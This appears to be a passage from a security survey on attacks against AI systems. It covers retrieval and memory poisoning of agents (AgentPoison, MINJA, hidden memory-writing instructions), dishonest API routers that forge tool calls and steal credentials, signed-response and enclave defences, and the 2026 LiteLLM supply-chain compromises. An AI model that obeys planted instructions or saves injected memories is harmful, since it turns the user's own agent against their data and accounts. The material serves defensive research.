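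Many commercial systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that rerankers trained only on ordinary documents cut PoisonedRAG's success against a small Llama 3 model from 72.6% to 34.8% or 31.6%, depending on the reranker. Part of the defence was to append the question to every candidate, which removed the advantage of planted texts that already contained it. They then wrote passages in the style that rerankers favour and altered about 1% of the text. This made the attack effective again, even with a single planted document, though the full version requires access to the reranker's parameters. The lower rates therefore apply to attackers who have not prepared for a reranker.

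*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes other defences by where they act: controls on where documents come from, filters on retrieved candidates, limits on a passage's influence after retrieval, and rules about who may retrieve what. *RAGuard* (2026) combines a retriever trained on attacks with a later filter. It does not address attackers who flood a collection with irrelevant documents, because a filter cannot restore a good passage that the search missed.

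### AgentPoison and MINJA

Some agents look up records of past tasks and use them as examples. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked three such agents in *AgentPoison*: one that drove a simulated car, one that answered questions and one that handled health records. The attacker adds a few records that pair a harmful action with a trigger, a short phrase optimised so that any request containing it has a vector far from those of normal requests. When a request contains the trigger, the agent retrieves the planted records and imitates them. It handles other requests almost as before.

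This attacker needs permission to add records to the agent's memory or knowledge base, and the trigger must appear in a user's request. Chen and colleagues also let the attacker inspect the encoder while optimising the trigger, but the triggers often worked on other encoders too.

The AgentPoison paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, which corresponds to the 81.2% of tests in which every record the agent retrieved was a planted one. The harmful outcome occurred in 62.6% of tests, and some of those cases may have been ordinary errors. One version of the health-records agent was right only 37.7% of the time without any attack. On that version, AgentPoison and a rival attack each led to the harmful outcome in 65.6% of tests, although the agent retrieved only planted records in every AgentPoison test and in just 31.1% of the rival's.

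*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that requires neither write permission nor a trigger, only queries that any user can send. For example, a medical agent might save each question with the reasoning that answered it. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent accepts this and saves the exchange. The attacker repeats this with shorter remarks until the memory contains a normal-looking question about A paired with reasoning about B. When someone else asks about A, the agent retrieves that record as an example and may return B's prescription.

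An attack that only requires sending queries assumes less about the attacker than one that requires editing the database. An ordinary account is enough to send queries, while editing requires a privileged account, a break-in or a source that accepts contributions from strangers. In MINJA, the agent also saves the false record through its normal saving function, so a check for unauthorised changes to the database would not detect it.

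MINJA requires different users to share one memory. Dong and colleagues argue that if each user has a separate memory, an attacker could hijack the victim's account, which is easier than gaining control of the whole system. But the attack would then lose much of its appeal, because not just any user could carry it out.

Across agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attack queries made the agent produce the false reasoning it would store, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim triggered it. The memories were small, with the health-records agent starting from four records and the main test mixing 15 attack queries with 50 harmless ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, success on one hospital database fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. Success stayed above 80% in two other settings, so a fuller memory does not reliably protect an agent.

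GPT-4o, screening queries with instructions to flag anything potentially risky, caught 123 of 135 attack queries for that hospital database but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones.

### Memory in newer assistants

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that hides instructions in a document a user asks an assistant to read. The instructions tell the assistant to save a false fact about the user, such as a standing wish to have exported files uploaded to a certain address. The attacker needs neither an account nor a shared memory, but the attack has three stages. The assistant must save the false fact, retrieve it in a later session and act on it.

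The table covers false memories meant to change an agent's actions, in experiments where the assistant decided what to save. The last two columns cover later requests on a related topic.

| Model | Memory written | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
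| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The models differ much more in what they save to memory than in what they do afterwards, so the decision to save seems the best place for a defence. Sonnet 4.6 saved false preferences and beliefs more often, in 64.2% of cases. In tests of the whole chain with related requests, 3.0% to 66.0% of attacks on agents' actions succeeded, depending on the model. These rates are below MINJA's 76.8%, but the attacker also has much less access.

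Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the weakness exists in real products but not how often an attack would work.

Instructions not to save memories from outside content helped some models considerably. With an optimised version of this warning, GPT-5.5 saved false preferences and beliefs in 1.2% of cases instead of 99.8%. After the attacker adapted to the warning, the rate rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6. Marking the document as untrusted and forbidding memories from marked text worked better on those two models, with rates of 4.8% and 3.2% against the adapted attack, but DeepSeek still saved them in 67.4% of cases. The same kind of marking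 had done little against altered tasks in *Beyond Instruction Override*. Perhaps models follow a ban on one specific action more reliably than a general warning to be careful.

An attack's success also depends on the software that manages memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one poisoned tool result to long series of tasks and followed its effects through five memory systems. In tests that centred on GPT-5.6 Luna, all five were susceptible, but to very different degrees. Tailoring the planted text to each memory system increased the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

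Some ordinary features of memory make attacks harder. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that many systems save only selected facts, an obstacle that earlier research on attacks had assumed away. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises a web-page attack that worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent. But according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), saving and retrieving eagerly makes agents better at long tasks as well as easier to poison.

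### Guessing the question and reaching the collection

In most of the document experiments, the attacker knows the question in advance, and the planted text is already in the collection, where it competes on wording alone. Real attackers often lack these advantages. *Divide and Doubt* (September 2026) still includes both, adding passages written for specific questions to fixed copies of the Wikipedia collections that PoisonedRAG used. A full estimate of risk would also include the probability that the text gets into the collection at all, which these experiments set to one.

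On the first point, the attacker seems to need to guess the topic more than the exact words. The PoisonedRAG attack worked almost as well when a model reworded the questions. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, assistants retrieved false preferences and beliefs for 90% to 95% of later requests on a related topic, but for only 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. Many valuable topics are easy to guess, such as which product to buy or where to send an invoice. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) targets opinions on a whole topic instead of the answer to one question. The objection remains strong where an attacker wants to corrupt a system's answers in general, because each planted text affects few questions.

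Getting a text into the collection is harder with some sources than with others. A public search engine can take a site's reputation into account, so a new page may never rank highly. The benchmark results provide little evidence about this case. On an internal wiki or a shared drive, an employee or an intruder may be able to add a document that the retriever treats like any other. Wikipedia is somewhere in between. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents, but the collection would also have to copy a page before other editors repaired it.

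Attacks on memory can avoid the ranking problem because the user hands the text to the assistant. Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies in 14 industries doing this for advertising. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons containing hidden instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts. It counted attempts, not successes, but the figures show that ordinary businesses, as well as researchers, consider the method worth trying.

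### Tracing harm back to its source

In a RAG system, a planted passage normally stays in the collection until someone removes it. An investigator who knows which passages the model read can examine each one, but this takes judgement because a false passage may look like any other. Korn could recognise the planted passages from a label in their identifiers, which a real attacker would not provide.

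Text planted in an agent's memory may not survive in its original form. *MemoryDojo* describes the memory after session t as M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t), where τ_t is the record of that session and U is whatever the system does to save it, such as extracting facts, merging entries or rewriting them. The next session draws on M_t rather than the email or web page that influenced it. If U has rewritten the planted sentence, a search for the original wording or its hash will find nothing. The false entry may also read like a real user preference.

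A planted memory can go months without causing harm if the user asks only about other things, which gives the attacker time to delete the original web page. Some systems save memories in a separate process after the conversation, so an entry's timestamp may not match when the agent read the document.

The false information can also spread to other memory entries. *MemoryDojo* calls it "persistence" when an agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, and "propagation" when later entries pass on the false information. Suppose an email leads an agent to save a false preference for copying all invoices to an outside address. The agent follows it in March and saves a record of what it did. In April it finds the March record and treats the copying as usual procedure. Deleting the false preference would not remove that record, which might not mention the email.

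## Measurements of the routers between applications and models

A router's operator does not need to get the model to follow malicious instructions, as someone who plants a document does. In 2026 three research groups tested routers on the open market, and two more measured what a malicious router could do to a coding agent.

### Why two encrypted connections do not protect a request

Developers add a router by changing one setting, replacing the provider's web address with the router's. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, then confirms only that the agent has reached the address in its settings. The router has to decrypt each request to determine which model it specifies, then forwards the request over a second TLS connection.

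An ordinary interceptor would have to break the encryption, forge a certificate or hijack the route. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a router's operator does not have to do any of this, because the user chose the router as the other end of the connection. Stricter checks on that connection would only confirm that the agent had reached the router. Encrypting everything from the agent to the provider would prevent tampering, but it would also hide the model's name, which the router needs to forward the request.

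Routers can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) repeats an example from Liu and colleagues' study in which a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller buys from an aggregator, and the aggregator uses OpenRouter, a large routing service that forwards the request to the company hosting the model. All four can read and change the exchange. The developer configured only the reseller's address and cannot see the rest of the chain. An honest router in the chain cannot detect whether another one has altered an answer.

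Luo and colleagues examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter. They judged that a custom connection would make sense for 25 of them, all agents or chat interfaces, and 23 of those supported one.

### Injected code and stolen credentials

In April 2026 Liu and colleagues reported tests of 428 routers. They bought access to 28 from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. For each router, according to Crosley, they opened an account, sent a coding agent's work through it and ran every returned tool call in a sandbox, an isolated environment that monitored network connections, files and running processes. The tasks led the agent to run commands and install packages, as a developer's agent would. Some of the traffic contained canary credentials, planted keys with no legitimate use, so any use of one reveals theft.

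| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) |
| Led to use of a planted Amazon Web Services (AWS) credential | 0 | 17 (4.3%) |
| Led to theft from a planted Ethereum cryptocurrency key | 0 | 1 (0.3%) |

These counts are probably too low. Liu and colleagues counted an injection only if the router rewrote a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. They counted a stolen AWS credential only if someone later used it, so they would have missed an operator who stored keys without using them. Two of the nine injecting routers did so selectively, so a short test could have missed them, and others may have gone undetected for the same reason.

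The counts also describe paths more than individual operators, because a tested router may have passed its traffic to another router that was responsible. The figures do not show that paid routers are worse than free ones. With one case among 28 paid routers, the 95% confidence interval for the paid rate is about 0.1% to 18%.

To study how an honest-looking router can become dangerous, Liu and colleagues also deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators used. Strangers generated 100 million tokens with it, and the researchers could see traffic from more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The traffic from at least one session contained several other credentials. A router operator who builds a service on leaked keys therefore exposes customers to whoever else controls those keys.

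For the other study, the researchers set up decoys on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys were copies of common router software with known flaws or weak passwords. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Other people's routing services then began sending their customers' traffic through the decoys. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. Whoever controlled a decoy could have inserted commands into any of these sessions. In 401 of them, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval.

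The people running those sessions had probably never heard of the decoys. Vetting a router therefore has limited value, because even a careful customer can investigate only the company they pay, not its suppliers.

### A later survey found no injections

In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 routers that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). They repeated most of the tests 11 to 18 days later. Each time, they sent each router up to 50 requests per model for ordinary code and set-up instructions. An automated filter looked for suspicious package names, commands, web addresses and encoded text, and the researchers read every answer it flagged. None of the 3,332 responses contained a confirmed injection.

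If every response were an independent trial, this result would put the rate of confirmed injections below 0.09%, with 95% confidence. But responses from the same router are not independent, because an honest operator who returns one clean answer will probably return 200 clean answers. For someone choosing a router, the number of routers tested matters more. Even if the test could catch every dishonest operator, finding none among 20 would be compatible with up to about 14% of operators being dishonest.

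The same survey also found that some routers returned tool calls when tools had been disabled. In many requests, the researchers declared a tool that did nothing and told the model not to use any tools. Four routers still returned calls to this tool in the October tests, 30 in all, of which 24 came from one router. The official APIs returned none, and the routers returned none when retested. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether a router had removed the restriction, the model had ignored it or an error had occurred in translating between formats. An application should therefore itself refuse calls to tools it has disabled, since the instruction may be lost or ignored.

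### Whether the two surveys conflict

One survey found nine injecting routers and the other found none, but 20 routers are too few to show that the results conflict. If 9 in 428 routers inject code, the chance that 20 routers drawn independently are all clean is (1 − 9/428)^20, or about 65%. Wu and colleagues tested paid services, so the paid routers in the other survey are a closer match. At their rate of 1 in 28, the chance is (27/28)^20, or about 48%. Wu and colleagues could screen answers from only 19 of their 20 routers in October, which makes a clean result slightly more likely.

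The calculation wrongly assumes that both surveys sampled the same market. Liu and colleagues drew mostly on Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Wu and colleagues found candidates by asking chatbots for recommendations, reading community lists and searching the web in English. For most of the sample they required an English interface, payment by credit card or PayPal, and a minimum deposit of no more than $15. This probably excluded many of the sellers in the earlier survey. Neither sample was random, so neither can give the share of all routers that inject code.

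The 428 routers may not be independent. Crosley notes that most of the free ones ran on two open-source templates. Several could also have shared an operator or an upstream supplier, in which case a few dishonest people could account for many of the cases.

The studies differed even more in what they sent through the routers. Liu and colleagues sent whole agent sessions, including tool calls and credentials, and executed what came back. Wu and colleagues sent single requests that contained no secrets and executed nothing, so an operator who attacks only valuable sessions would have had little reason to attack these requests. They also planted no credentials, so their survey provides no evidence for or against the 17 cases of AWS key use. Wu and colleagues advise against pooling the two rates, and the differences in sampling and workload support that advice.

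### Which model answered, and what the user paid for

A router can also cheat its customers by sending requests to a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. These services use the seller's own credentials to sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer does not offer it, and they do not disclose where they send requests. The researchers started with 92 projects that called a language model's API, drawn from two 2024 conferences, and found that 21 used a shadow API. In all, they found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers.

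An in-depth audit of three of the services covered 24 combinations of service and model. Each combination underwent a fingerprint test, which compares the answers to specially chosen questions with those typical of known models. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed, and three more gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three services.

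A failed fingerprint test suggests substitution but does not prove it. Zhang and colleagues do not extend their findings to the other 14 services, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* wrongly states that the researchers audited all 17.

Wu and colleagues found similar differences with newer models. They asked each router questions that the official model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. Seven of ten cheap routers differed from the official API on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few routers, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In the worst case, a router selling access to Claude Opus 5 answered 40.9% of the questions correctly, while the official API answered them all correctly. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of router and model,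 seven had changed status, so a single check doesn't reliably predict later service.

A low score may have causes other than a cheaper model. In a pilot, Opus 5 answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when told to refuse those it did not know, and 20 of 40 without that instruction. A router that adds its own instructions could cause a similar drop. A normal score also does not rule out substitution. In simulations that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, the test raised a flag only 4.0% of the time.

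The routers' token counts provide some evidence of added instructions. For identical requests, five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. On one question, the official count was 36, while three routers reported about 4,417. A long hidden instruction attached to every request would explain such a regular surplus, but an operator could produce the same figures by changing the reported count. The difference matters for security because a hidden instruction might influence everything the model does.

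Only one of the five routers let customers read their balance, and it charged for the extra tokens. Its bill matched its reported usage to the cent, so a customer who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. Cached input made up about 29% of its charge for Astra, and the extra tokens could explain almost all of that input. This came to only 11 cents in the test, but the same share of a company's bill could be substantial.

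The model name and token count in an application's log usually come from the router, so both may be false. The application needs an official reference to check them.

### What a dishonest router can do to a coding agent

The market surveys count dishonest routers but provide little evidence on whether agents would resist them. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026) tested four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) behind a router that the researchers controlled. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls that ran hostile code, introduced bugs, stole private data or installed compromised packages. They inserted each call once into a recorded run of each of three real software repair tasks, giving 1,200 runs for each set-up. Some insertions replaced the model's answer outright, while others came with an explanation that made the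 forged call look routine.

None of the agents blocked a forged call in any of the built-in permission modes tested. Claude Code's planning mode should only read files, but it enforces this by instructing the model, and forged answers bypass the model. Some agents have an automatic reviewer for risky calls, but in this experiment the reviewers' requests went through the same router, so it could tamper with the reviews too.

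The researchers did not test modes in which a person approves each command, and a person might have refused some of the calls. They also ran each combination of task and forged call only once per set-up, so the result may not hold for every project or configuration. Still, all the forged calls went through with each of the four models used behind Claude Code. The agent's success at its real task fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, so a developer who checked only whether the task had succeeded would rarely have noticed the forged calls.

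Checks outside the agent blocked some of the forged calls. A list of approved web domains and packages blocked 31% to 44%, depending on how the researchers had inserted the calls. A separate language model, which reviewed each call over a direct connection to its provider, blocked 39% to 64%. The reviewing models also blocked harmless calls, which made up 9% to 53% of everything they blocked, depending on the model and the type of insertion.

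A forged call can look harmless. Luo and colleagues had a router weaken the security of code that models wrote for APPS, a set of programming problems. Of the programs that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the weakness, because the tests checked whether a program worked, not whether it was secure. In a demonstration with Claude Code, the router changed one line of a repair to Django, a web framework, so that web pages would no longer neutralise hostile input from visitors. All the tests passed, and the agent reported that it had verified the repair. A developer could have seen the altered line in the code, but nothing showed that the router had changed it.

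### Why the client's record cannot prove what the provider sent

After an incident, an investigator may need to know whether a harmful command came from the model or from a router. The client's log cannot show which, because the client receives only what the router sends. Storing a hash with each record would reveal later changes to the record, but not the command's origin, because a forged command has the same hash as an identical one from the model.

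Other records may not supply the missing information. The router's operator controls the router's log. The provider knows what it sent, but if the customer bought resold access, the account belongs to the reseller and the provider may not know that the customer exists. According to Crosley, provider-side logs in the leaked-key study were not always enough to distinguish a router operator from an unrelated stranger or a longer chain of resellers.

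An investigator could send the same request directly to the provider, but a model's output varies from run to run, so a different answer would not prove tampering. Comparing many answers statistically can raise suspicion. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, a test of this kind flagged 54.2% of the runs in which the router had disguised its changes, well above the 5% false alarm rate that the test's threshold should produce. This result conflicts with their claim that nobody can catch such tampering afterwards. However, the test applies to a whole set of answers and cannot identify the command that the router changed.

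The three client-side defences that Liu and colleagues tested can block risky commands, flag unusual ones or help an investigator work out which sessions used a router, but none can establish where a command came from. That requires help from the provider or a change to the router.

### Signed responses

A provider could sign its answers so that the client can detect any change. Email systems already do something similar with DKIM, a standard that lets a receiving server verify a message after it has passed through several others. Luo and colleagues built a version called sign-c for agents.

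1. The user installs a small program beside the agent. It holds the provider's public key and a rule that every answer on this route must carry a signature. The key and the rule must reach the user by a channel that the router does not control.
2. The program signs each outgoing request, and the router forwards it to a gateway in front of the model. The gateway checks the request's signature.
3. When the model answers, the gateway extracts the parts that determine what the agent will do. These are the identifier, name and arguments of each tool call, the order of the calls and the reason the model stopped. The gateway puts them into a standard form.
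4. The gateway signs a short summary, b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩. Here s is the session, t the turn, q the request and c the set of extracted parts, while κ puts data into standard form and H takes its hash.
5. The router passes on the answer and the signature. It can read the answer but does not have the private key needed to sign a different one.
6. The user's program repeats the calculation on what has arrived. It releases the answer to the agent only if the signature is valid and the two summaries match.

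The session and turn numbers prevent the router from reusing an old answer, and the hash of the request ties the answer to that request. If the router removes the signature, the rule installed in step 1 makes the user's program reject the answer. The router's operator can still refuse to forward anything, but the user will notice.

Honest routers often change the spacing or the order of fields, which would invalidate a simpler signature over the entire answer. The standard form avoids this problem. In tests, sign-c rejected every altered tool call and none of 694 honest answers. The tests of honest traffic did not include answers that a router reassembles from a stream or converts between providers' formats, and either process could cause false rejections.

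When Luo and colleagues ran the gateway on their own router, it added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to answers that took the model about 17.8 seconds. Adoption is the greater obstacle, since Liu and colleagues found no provider that offers this kind of protection.

Signing also leaves much of the exchange unprotected. The signature does not cover ordinary prose, so a router could still change an explanation or advice that a person then follows. It does not cover token counts, which leaves the billing problem unsolved. It also omits the answer's model name, which Liu and colleagues' own proposal would include. If a provider used one key for several models, a router might therefore be able to substitute a cheaper model.

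A signature on the answer also does not protect secrets in the request, because the router reads the request before the provider receives it. Sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts the message between the user's program and the gateway, leaving only routing details such as the model's name readable. With that layer, the router could no longer collect keys from prompts and tool results.

### Attested routers

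AEGIS, a router by Xie and colleagues, is designed so that its own operator cannot read or change the traffic. The part that handles messages runs in an enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's owner. The enclave can provide attestation, which is hardware-backed cryptographic evidence of which program it is running.

1. The operator publishes the source code of the message-handling part, along with a hash of the finished program. The operator signs both and enters them in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
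2. The user, or a coding agent working for the user, reviews the code and builds the program from it. If the hash matches the published one, the user's software stores it as the only acceptable version.
3. At the start of a session, a program on the user's machine sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns a document signed by the hardware, which contains this number, the hash of the running program and a fingerprint of the certificate for the connection.
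4. The user's program checks all of these, and sends nothing confidential if any check fails.
5. The request then travels encrypted into the enclave. The operator's ordinary software chooses which provider account to use, but it can select a destination only by name, from a list fixed inside the program that the user reviewed.
6. The enclave sends the request unchanged to the provider and returns the answer unchanged. The operator receives the number of tokens for billing, but not the text.

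AEGIS checks the router before the user releases any data, whereas a signature lets the user check an answer only after the router has seen the request. AEGIS also protects an answer while it is still arriving, which matters for coding agents because they may act on an early tool call before the model has finished.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, compared with 3.7 for the same router outside an enclave. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for four megabytes. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. The user also has to review the code again whenever the message-handling part changes. Xie and colleagues kept that part to 851 lines to make this practical. In a small trial with ten planted flaws, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, which suggests that a user should not rely on a single automated review.

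AEGIS does not hide the size and timing of messages. This is a weakness because researchers have previously reconstructed text from the lengths of the fragments in which a model's answer arrives, and a router's operator can observe those lengths more easily than an outsider can. Padding the messages inside the enclave would help, but AEGIS does not yet do so.

AEGIS also depends on secure hardware, and researchers have broken other enclaves with side-channel attacks. It assumes that the provider and the model are honest. The operator can still cut off the service or falsify its own usage records.

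Chains of routers remain a problem too. Xie and colleagues tested AEGIS with OpenRouter as one of its destinations, and OpenRouter can read the requests it receives even though the operator of AEGIS cannot. The design could also require the next router to prove what it is running, but the prototype does not include this.

| | Signed responses (sign-c) | Attested router (AEGIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must adopt it, besides the user | The provider | The router's operator |
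| Altered tool calls | The user's program rejects them | The operator cannot make them |
| Altered prose | No protection | The operator cannot make them |
| Secrets in prompts | Readable by the router without the optional encryption | Hidden from the operator, apart from clues in size and timing |
| Median added time | 2.97 ms | 5.7 ms for small requests |
| Proof of origin to keep in a log | The provider's signature | None, unless the operator adds signed receipts |

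Router operators can adopt AEGIS without waiting for providers, but an operator who profits from stealing keys will not adopt it, and customers gain only if they refuse to use routers without attestation. Signatures require a few large providers to offer them, but users could then check answers from any router that passed the signatures on.

Signatures also help investigators. If the client saves the tool calls, the summary and the signature, anyone with the provider's public key can later confirm that the provider sent those calls. AEGIS protects a live session, so the client's saved copy is again only a record of what arrived. Neither remedy establishes that a command was safe. If a model obeys an instruction on a poisoned web page and produces a harmful tool call, the provider will still sign it and the enclave will still deliver it unaltered.

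## Documented compromises of packages, tools and skills

A company can avoid unknown router operators by running a router on its own servers, but it still depends on whoever publishes the software. Many teams use LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and locally run models through one interface. In 2026, attackers twice published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the machines that installed them.

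### LiteLLM in March 2026

The first attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build pipeline used to look for flaws. The pipeline is the automated system that tests and publishes LiteLLM's releases. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers broke into one of Trivy's repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and on 19 March changed the version labels there to point to a malicious release. LiteLLM's pipeline did not require a particular version of Trivy, so it ran the malicious one.

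*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes two further weaknesses. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner could therefore read credentials it did not need. The attackers used them to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python packages. LiteLLM found no malicious code in the main branch of its source repository, so a customer who reviewed that code before upgrading would have found nothing wrong.

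The malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, began appearing at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and anything stored in environment variables, where programs often keep their API keys. The code sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 also installed a file that ran the malware whenever any Python program started.

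The attack was discovered because the attackers made a mistake: their malware started a new Python process, which triggered the malware again, and a developer's computer ran out of memory. The developer traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the findings through FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch was the first to report the release to PyPI. Someone with control of the LiteLLM owner's account then closed the public discussion on GitHub, and hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. Proulx (2026) adds in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* that the attackers used a maintainer's account to make 70 private repositories public.

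Accounts differ on how long the malware was available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined it after about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, of which 1 hour and 19 minutes passed before anyone reported it. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and estimates that people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. Those downloads would average almost 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, well above the normal rate for all versions. Over two and a half hours, they would average about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

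Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its packages. Some people who had never chosen to install LiteLLM were exposed because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as a dependency. Any that did not specify a version could have fetched the malware that day.

Build logs helped users find out whether they were affected. An automated system that builds software usually logs the name and version of each package it installs. LiteLLM published scripts, written by members of its community, that searched a company's build logs on GitHub and GitLab for the two bad versions. A company that still had its logs could identify the affected builds months after PyPI had deleted the packages.

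These scripts treated a build as clean if its log had expired or they lacked permission to read it. By default, they also searched only builds that started before 12:44 UTC, although by PyPI's account the malware remained available until about 13:11. A user who did not change that setting could have missed an infected build. A safer script would list the builds it could not check.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

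Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the second attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to a platform where the company ran experimental AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and decided to revoke the key, but nobody did. An attacker used it 136 days later, on 10 October.

The agents on this platform wrote code and proposed changes to LiteLLM's repositories, which required only limited permissions. But LiteLLM had given the platform a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the whole organisation. The attacker took the token and gained full control of every repository. Within minutes or hours, the attacker also had tokens belonging to two engineers.

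The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives a timeline for 21 October, when the attacker published the malware:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections on the release repository and directs the pipeline to a lookalike source repository |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
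| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes malicious Docker images |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the pipeline's runs |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Wang points out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

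After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images so that users could check where they came from. That would help against someone who stole a password and uploaded a file from elsewhere. In October, however, the attacker controlled what LiteLLM's own pipeline built. LiteLLM acknowledges that this pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release, which therefore carried a signature correctly identifying the pipeline as its source.

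LiteLLM's Docker images, which had been safe in March, spread the malware this time. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that tags such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images. Anyone who fetched an image by one of these tags while it pointed to an infected image received the malware without asking for a new version. LiteLLM says customers on its private enterprise release were unaffected.

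Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites findings by the security company Wiz that the package had about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon Web Services credentials. This suggests "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on a victim's account. It also means some credentials had been stolen, although Martin found no affected organisation that had publicly confirmed a breach.

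LiteLLM's records were more useful for investigating the attack than for preventing it. The attacker deleted the records of the pipeline runs that had stolen the engineers' tokens, but investigators could still date those runs to within a minute, so other evidence must have survived. Wang believes the attacker used several accounts to avoid suspicious entries in the audit logs. The malicious release came eleven days after the owner's token was stolen, and nobody at LiteLLM acted on any warning during that time.

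The records also did not allow a narrow response. LiteLLM traced every token it believed the attacker could have reached, then revoked all of its tokens anyway. This was probably sensible, because some of the company's earlier public statements about the attack had turned out to be wrong, and a single missed key had caused the incident.

### Why a gateway widens the damage

Suppose a company runs ten applications, each with its own keys to three model providers. An attacker who breaks into one application gets its three keys and access to its traffic. If all ten instead share a gateway, an attacker who controls it can spend from every provider account and can read and alter the traffic of all ten applications, as a dishonest router operator could.

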